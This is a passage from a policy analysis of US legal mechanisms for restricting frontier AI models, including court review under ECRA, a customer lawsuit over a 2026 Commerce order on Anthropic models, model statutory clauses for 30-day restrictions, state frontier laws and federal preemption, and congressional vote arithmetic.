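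The exemption is older than ECRA. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from this kind of court review. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that licensing depends on secret intelligence and diplomacy, and that officials could not work if every disappointed exporter sued. That argument is reasonable for decisions about which foreign factory may buy a machine tool, but less persuasive for orders that take a product away from Americans.

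ECRA requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before changing the export regulations, and to explain the proposed change. A letter to one company changes no regulation, so Commerce did not have to tell the committees about the June letter. According to Just Security, is-informed letters often precede broader public restrictions. Congress could require such a follow-up for AI models by having a letter lapse after a month or two unless BIS had published a control covering every comparable model.

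If Congress creates a power outside ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act will apply unless the new statute excludes it. But in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice that applied the Act's foreign affairs exception to the control of goods, data and technology crossing the border. Lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that judges will decide how far the exception reaches (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, 2025). Until they do, an agency could cite the exception to skip public comment on a rule about foreign users. Congress could rule that out with one sentence in the statute.

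### What a court can do under ECRA

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how far courts can still review decisions made under ECRA. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that ECRA tells the Secretary to list foreigners who pose threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism, and mentions human rights only in a different part of the statute.

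Since the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act, it had to show that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The agency must have plainly exceeded its authority and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", not just made an ordinary mistake in reading the law. The judges repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court quoted the same phrase in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

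Changji Esquel lost its appeal. The judges cited a clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out ECRA, provided no law prohibits it, and they gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy. They decided only that the company was unlikely to win on this argument and so could not get a preliminary injunction. The appeal did not include the company's separate claim under the Constitution's due process clause.

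Anthropic would have had trouble meeting the same standard. The objection that section 744.22 concerns only certain countries is based on a regulation, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that breaking a regulation can ever count as *ultra vires*. The judges also gave no weight to an unenacted bill, so the Remote Access Security Act would have been little help. It is also unclear whether *Loper Bright* makes these cases easier, since the Supreme Court based it on the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that ECRA excludes.

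The company's best remaining argument is that Commerce skipped the public comment required by section 4817, since that requirement is in the statute itself. But when the comment must take place is open to dispute, and the company would not win by showing only that Commerce had crossed an unclear limit.

### Constitutional claims

The Constitution still applies when Congress has barred the usual court review. The leading example involves Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, which had bought several wind farm projects in Oregon. According to the National Law Review, the projects were near restricted airspace used by the Navy, and President Obama prohibited Ralls from owning them on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The statute he acted under barred courts from reviewing his decision.

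In 2014 the D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled that the order had taken Ralls's property without due process. Ralls was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence, according to a summary in Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). This was still a considerable change, because until then the government had typically shared nothing about the basis for its decisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

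Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* to ask for Amazon's findings, which were probably not classified. The government would have answered that Ralls already owned its wind farm projects, whereas the Supreme Court held in 1904 that no company has a vested right to trade with foreigners. Anthropic could have replied that it had lost its American customers too because of the order. But Commerce had not formally required it to stop serving them, so the outcome is hard to predict. A developer would have a much stronger property claim against a law that openly shut down a model for everyone.

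Neither argument would have brought a quick ruling. Ralls got its ruling almost two years after Obama's order, and in an emergency courts often let the government act first and hear the company afterwards. Congress could spare companies the lawsuit by writing a right to see the unclassified evidence into the statute.

A company can also claim that officials punished it for its opinions. In February 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military use of the company's models. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk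 designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Anthropic did worse in a separate, narrower case about the same dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that national security concerns justified keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. A company's chances may therefore depend heavily on which claim it brings and how much the judges defer to officials. Anthropic would have found it harder to show retaliation in the June order, because the bypass gave officials a reason unrelated to the company's views. The remarks about its attitude would have been useful evidence, but probably not enough.

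### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management tools for lawyers, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind while a model is offline may never catch up.

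Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other laws allow and had taken away its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That argument was fairly weak on its own, since section 744.22 can apply to items not on the control list.

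A customer in this position also has to show that the government, not the supplier, caused its loss. Legion therefore stressed in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command backed by penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion was probably answering the objection that Commerce never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. It could also point to its Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly.

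The court never ruled on any of this. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the news that Commerce had withdrawn the order. A company that withdraws this early can normally sue again if the government repeats the order.

The end of the restriction did not automatically end the lawsuit. Federal courts dismiss a case as moot when a ruling can no longer help whoever sued. But they make exceptions when the government could easily resume what it was doing, or when a restriction ends too quickly for a court to review and is likely to happen again to the same company. Legion could have tried both arguments, but it had little reason to pay lawyers to make them once it had its model back.

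Short restrictions could escape review this way every time. Congress cannot order courts to decide moot cases, but it could let a company sue for a token sum over an unlawful restriction. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a claim for a single dollar can keep a case from becoming moot after the disputed conduct has ended. Other developers would then learn whether the restriction had been legal.

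### Pressure without an order

Suppose an official phones a developer and warns that an export control is likely unless the company removes a feature. If the company complies, customers lose the feature, but there is no order for a judge to review and no document for Congress to demand. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, which the public knows because the company and reporters disclosed it.

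Courts can sometimes help when officials use threats to suppress protected speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with the group. An AI developer could bring a similar case, but it would have to sue an agency whose approval or contracts it may later need. Its customers would have more difficulty suing. In another 2024 case, the Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their harm.

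A duty to keep records would be more useful. The Federal Communications Commission already generally requires lobbyists to file a public summary within two business days of a meeting about a pending regulation. For AI models, the duty should fall on any government official who asks a developer to delay, limit or change a model. The official would record the request, the reason, the legal authority and whether the company is free to refuse.

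Companies may talk less freely if they expect a congressional committee to read the notes. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring records only of requests for action, so an engineer could still call CAISI about a strange test result without creating a file. The records could also stay confidential for a few months. Officials could still break the rule, but a company that kept its own notes could prove it.

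### What Congress can demand and what it can block

Ordinary members of Congress can write to an agency, but they usually cannot make it answer. ECRA, however, lets the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction demand any information that Commerce has obtained under the export regulations. The minority party can therefore get records without winning a vote, but ECRA sets no deadline for handing them over. Only the full committee can decide to publish confidential material, and it must first find that secrecy would be "contrary to the national interest".

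Congress can also make an agency wait before it acts, as it did with supercomputers and nuclear licences. Today, the president must usually notify Congress 30 days before the government formally offers a large arms sale to another country, or 15 days before for NATO members and a few other close allies. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval.

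The resolution has to go to the president because of *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa. Immigration officials let him remain in the United States, but the House voted by itself to reverse their decision. The Supreme Court ruled that the vote was an exercise of lawmaking power because it changed a person's legal rights. Such a measure must pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it.

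This makes disapproval very difficult. A president will normally veto a resolution against his own administration's decision, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

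Congress seems never to have stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to push through 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions of disapproval, but Trump vetoed them all and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The waiting period can still affect a sale. In 1986 both chambers voted against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to win over senators. The attempt to override his veto then failed by one vote.

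A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date. Congress can then end the power by declining to renew it, without passing a bill that the president could veto. But a useful power could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. Since 2014 it has used such a ban to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws, and courts have enforced the ban against federal prosecutors. These bans are usually part of large spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. But they normally last only a year, and they work much better for stopping an agency than for making it do careful work.

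### The fight over chip licences

The 2026 dispute over selling AI chips to China tested several of these tools. On 23 July Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used ECRA to demand records about a gap in the chip rules, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A January 2025 rule required chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC to assume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless they had checked the customer. That rule depended on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that when the administration stopped enforcing that requirement, factories could again make chips for unvetted middlemen.

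On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, account for about 31% of the approved chips.

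A Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries of the approved chips had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Commerce defended the approvals by pointing to a January 2026 rule that lets it consider such sales case by case.

In October 2021 the committee published similar data, which showed 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC. Commerce objected more generally that an "arbitrary snapshot" could politicise licensing, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The objection had some merit, because 80 of the 113 Huawei licences were for goods that were not sensitive. But regular reporting is the answer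 to misleading extracts, because a committee could not pick the most embarrassing six months if Commerce had to publish totals every quarter.

These disclosures were also slow. The 2021 and 2026 figures came out about six months after the periods they covered, and the data in Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) was almost a year old. Figures that old may be good enough for judging a licensing policy, but they would come too late to help a company whose model is offline for 18 days. A statute on models would therefore need to require automatic notice to Congress within hours or days.

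As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Senator Jim Banks got a version into the Senate's defence bill in July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported, but the House-passed defence bill had no comparable provision.

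Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had agreed by early December to put the act in the final defence bill. Neither chamber had yet passed that final text. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell chips, which are one generation above the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Neither account mentions the 30-day review, so negotiators may have dropped it.

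If they did, Congress probably gave up little. A president who wanted to sell a chip could have vetoed each resolution, whereas a ban in the defence bill needs his signature only once, and that bill has passed every year for decades. Trump has also said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China. Lobbyists and the White House had removed a weaker chip measure from the previous year's defence bill, so the change in 2026 owed a lot to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The licence records added to the pressure, but nobody can tell how much.

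Congress wanted tighter limits on chips than the president did, but it might want looser limits on models, as many members did in June. In either case, the president can use a veto to protect the original decision. So if Congress wants a real check on model restrictions, it should make them expire automatically instead of relying on its power to cancel them.

### Model clauses for a 30-day restriction

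A statute could put these checks together as follows. The day numbers count from the day of the order.

1. The Secretary may restrict a covered model for up to 30 days after finding in writing that it gives people a specific dangerous ability that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. The order must name its legal authority, describe the danger, use the narrowest restriction likely to work and set a test that the company can pass to end it.
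3. On the same day, the Secretary must give the company all the unclassified evidence and whatever it needs to repeat the government's tests. A representative with a security clearance may see the classified evidence.
4. Within 24 hours, the Secretary must send the order and the evidence to the leaders of the responsible committees. Within three days, the Secretary must publish the order without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
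5. By day 5, the company may submit its own evidence, including comparisons with other models. Officials must keep its technical information confidential.
6. By day 7, a federal judge must decide whether the order can stay in force.
7. By day 12, a panel of technical experts who had no part in the order must recommend keeping, narrowing or lifting it. The Secretary must decide by day 14 and give reasons. If the Secretary misses that date, the order lapses unless the judge allows up to three more days.
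8. If the company says it has passed the test in the order, the Secretary has three days to check and lift the restriction.
9. The order ends on day 30. The Secretary may renew it once, for another 30 days, with new evidence and the judge's approval. Any longer restriction needs a published rule that covers all comparable models.
10. An official who asks a developer to delay, limit or change a model without an order must record the request within two working days and send a copy to the committees. The developer may refuse without penalty.
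11. The company and its customers may challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, and may claim one dollar if it was unlawful, even after it has ended.
12. Within 60 days of the order's end, the Secretary must report to Congress on its costs and results. The power to issue new orders expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

Under this timetable, Anthropic would have received Amazon's prompts on 12 June, and a judge would have ruled by 19 June. The Secretary's decision would have been due on 26 June, the day Lutnick actually began to loosen the controls. Fable 5 might not have come back sooner if the judge had sided with the government. But OpenAI and other developers could have read the order and tested their own models against it within days.

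## State laws and the votes needed for a federal statute

A statute with clauses like these would also have to settle what happens to the states' own laws on frontier models. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts state law, which means that it overrides state laws that conflict with it and can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

Most of the technology industry wants preemption so that companies have one set of rules to follow. Safety groups mainly want binding duties, such as audits and incident reports. Nearly every federal bill on frontier models therefore trades new duties for developers for limits on the states' power to regulate them.

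Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without that trade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws are already preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

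Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the commission. Courts have not settled the question. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any judge ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Butler is probably right that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Companies that want a dependable national rule need Congress to pass one.

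### What the states require

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers:

- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that cross its compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.
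- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.
- Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Representative Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws, which it describes as covering transparency, auditing and protection for whistleblowers.

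Other states may follow. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10^26 compute threshold. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce it. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November.

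The California and New York laws make companies disclose risks, but they do not let officials take a model off the market. Congress could therefore create a federal power to restrict models without changing either law. The bills include preemption because it attracts votes and company support.

### The preemption on offer

| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
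| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI, and general laws |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | The power to add duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing rules |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Laws weaker than the federal one | Stronger laws |
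| Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, to an extent the negotiators have not disclosed | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft | Not public | Not public |

The June draft would have displaced the most state law. Besides the frontier laws, it would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws, but the bill's text did not distinguish that from preempting them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

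In return, large frontier developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the draft also authorised $100 million a year for Commerce's testing centre, ten times its present budget.

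On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which sets a federal minimum that states can add to. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, it would replace California's 15-day limit, but New York's stricter 72-hour limit would still apply. Under a freeze like the one in the June draft, neither state's deadline would apply.

A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law does but let companies keep the results private. Congress could avoid some lawsuits by having courts compare the laws one duty at a time instead of asking which is more protective overall. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear whether her version does this.

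Neither version of the FRONTIER Act clearly addresses state orders that a company withdraw a model. The July bill's limits on state power concern transparency, audits and incident reports. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the bill's emergency section as the exclusive route for "any federal actor", which does not include a governor. A court might still find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

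### The arguments over a single rule

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that states could define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws already place conflicting demands on companies by requiring age checks while limiting the personal data needed to make them. He thinks the costs fall hardest on small businesses. CCIA's economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions.

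Some lawmakers cite competition with China as a reason to avoid separate state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, told MeriTalk that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different laws.

These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for frontier models. California, New York and the failed Utah bill all put their heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, which can afford lawyers in several states. The three texts are also so similar that a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest deadline and publishing one detailed safety plan.

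Opposition to the three-year freeze came from both parties. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court against laws it was not meant to cover. They also complained that the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections. That complaint was unfair to the draft's sections on frontier developers, which were stricter than California's law in requiring audits. It was fairer as a criticism of the whole clause, because the freeze covered the development of every AI model, while the audits applied to only a few companies.

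Fiefia, who signed the letter, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and says "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Butler wants Congress to copy the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without a general ban on state laws. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, opposes preempting state rules on developing or using AI.

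The draft lost some likely supporters because of its preemption clause. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that preemption made it harmful on balance. Representative Ted Lieu and the other Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The supporters Hendrix lists include two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members would have had fewer state laws to follow.

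The case for a single national rule is strongest for orders that stop a model. A developer can send slightly different incident reports to California and New York with little extra work, but it would struggle to withdraw a model from one state without disrupting customers elsewhere. States also lack the classified intelligence that might justify a shutdown. Congress could reserve those orders for federal officials and leave state reporting laws in place.

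### The votes after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats, their best general election result since 1990, and Republicans won at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Skinner reported in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026) that three races were still open on 2 December, one in Minnesota that had gone to a recount and two in Louisiana with runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who caucus with them.

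The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Getting votes from four Republican senators, about one in eleven, looks achievable because several have sponsored AI safety bills. Getting eleven would require a quarter of the party's senators. About one in six House Republicans would also have to vote in favor, and all of these members would be voting against a president of their own party.

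House leaders could lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, however, each Democrat who votes no means that leaders need one more Republican to end debate. If ten Democratic senators refused to accept preemption, leaders would need 14 Republicans instead of four.

Strong preemption would make Trump more likely to sign the bill but would lose Democratic votes, and he might veto a bill with weak preemption. The 99–1 vote shows that a freeze on state laws had little support when it came with no federal protections, but it is weaker evidence about a freeze combined with audits and fines.

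Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, avoids the 60-vote requirement. It probably could not be used to create a power to restrict models, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The president could also veto a reconciliation bill.

Trump has not ruled out every AI law. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In December he signed a bipartisan law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. He praised its Democratic sponsors by name, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. That law gave him something he wanted, but mandatory limits on models would restrict an industry he wants to speed up.

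### Three routes to passage

A stand-alone bill gives Congress the most room to write the rules carefully, but it moves slowly. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills plus the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee approved the 11 in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined vote in December. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to start again in January.

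The annual defence act is more likely to pass because Congress treats it as essential. It can also survive a veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the act, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term.

But this route is also slow for frontier models. The current defence act is nearly finished and deals with chips, so the next opportunity is the fiscal 2028 act, which Congress would probably complete in December 2027. A few leaders also settle the final text in private, often within days of the vote. A framework meant to replace secret letters with public rules would benefit from open hearings first.

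The third route is to start with a narrow law on reporting and testing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering mandatory incident reports, so Trump might accept them.

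A narrow law could also leave state laws in place, which would avoid the hardest dispute but give companies less reason to support it. Some safety groups might object that reports do not stop a dangerous model, and Commerce would keep its current export powers. Congress could partly address that objection, without limiting the states, by adding a few rules for is-informed letters about models, such as requiring that they be published promptly and carry an expiry date.

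### Rival committees

Some incoming committee chairs oppose a separate AI committee, but Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee in the House. He could probably create one in January with Democratic votes alone. Select committees usually hold hearings and write reports, but most can't send bills to the floor, so one on AI might inform members without speeding up a law.

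In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues write that Schumer has not taken a position on the idea. Opponents could filibuster a resolution to create a Senate or joint committee, so it might also need 60 votes.

Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that AI is one of her three legislative priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has written a framework that would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents, according to Crowell & Moring. More than 50 advocacy groups want party leaders to choose chairs who oppose preemption of stronger state laws and who refuse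 money from technology super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited sums.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and advise Congress after incidents. The caucus cannot hold committee votes, but it could supply some of the Republican votes needed for an override.

### Where the companies and leaders stand

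OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's argument. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to delay a model.

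Neither these statements nor the September accord commits a company to a particular bill. Anthropic has gone furthest by drafting legislation, though its objections also helped stall the Senate talks.

The companies have a financial stake in the details. A national rule could spare them state duties, and the largest developers would bear expensive federal duties more easily than smaller rivals. The companies and their executives are also funding political campaigns. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules in place of state ones. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the developers, has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

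The White House prefers what Trump calls "self-policing". According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats could find common ground in the March framework, which called for Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs and respect intellectual property. But those subjects have little to do with deciding when to stop a dangerous model, so a deal on them could pass without any rules for restricting models.

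Jeffries told ABC News in September that Congress must "act urgently" on AI (*House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That month, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He has since supported chip restrictions in the defence bill, which suggests that Republican leaders will accept limits aimed at China more readily than limits on American developers.

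In the Senate, Schumer has promised investigations of Nvidia and the administration but has not endorsed a frontier bill. John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, has already negotiated over a power to block releases, so at least some senior Republicans may accept such a power if the bill also preempts state laws. Stan reported that the draft he worked on with Cruz and Klobuchar would override state AI laws. Trahan's rewrite would protect the stronger state laws. AP found in early December that lawmakers had not agreed which approach to take.
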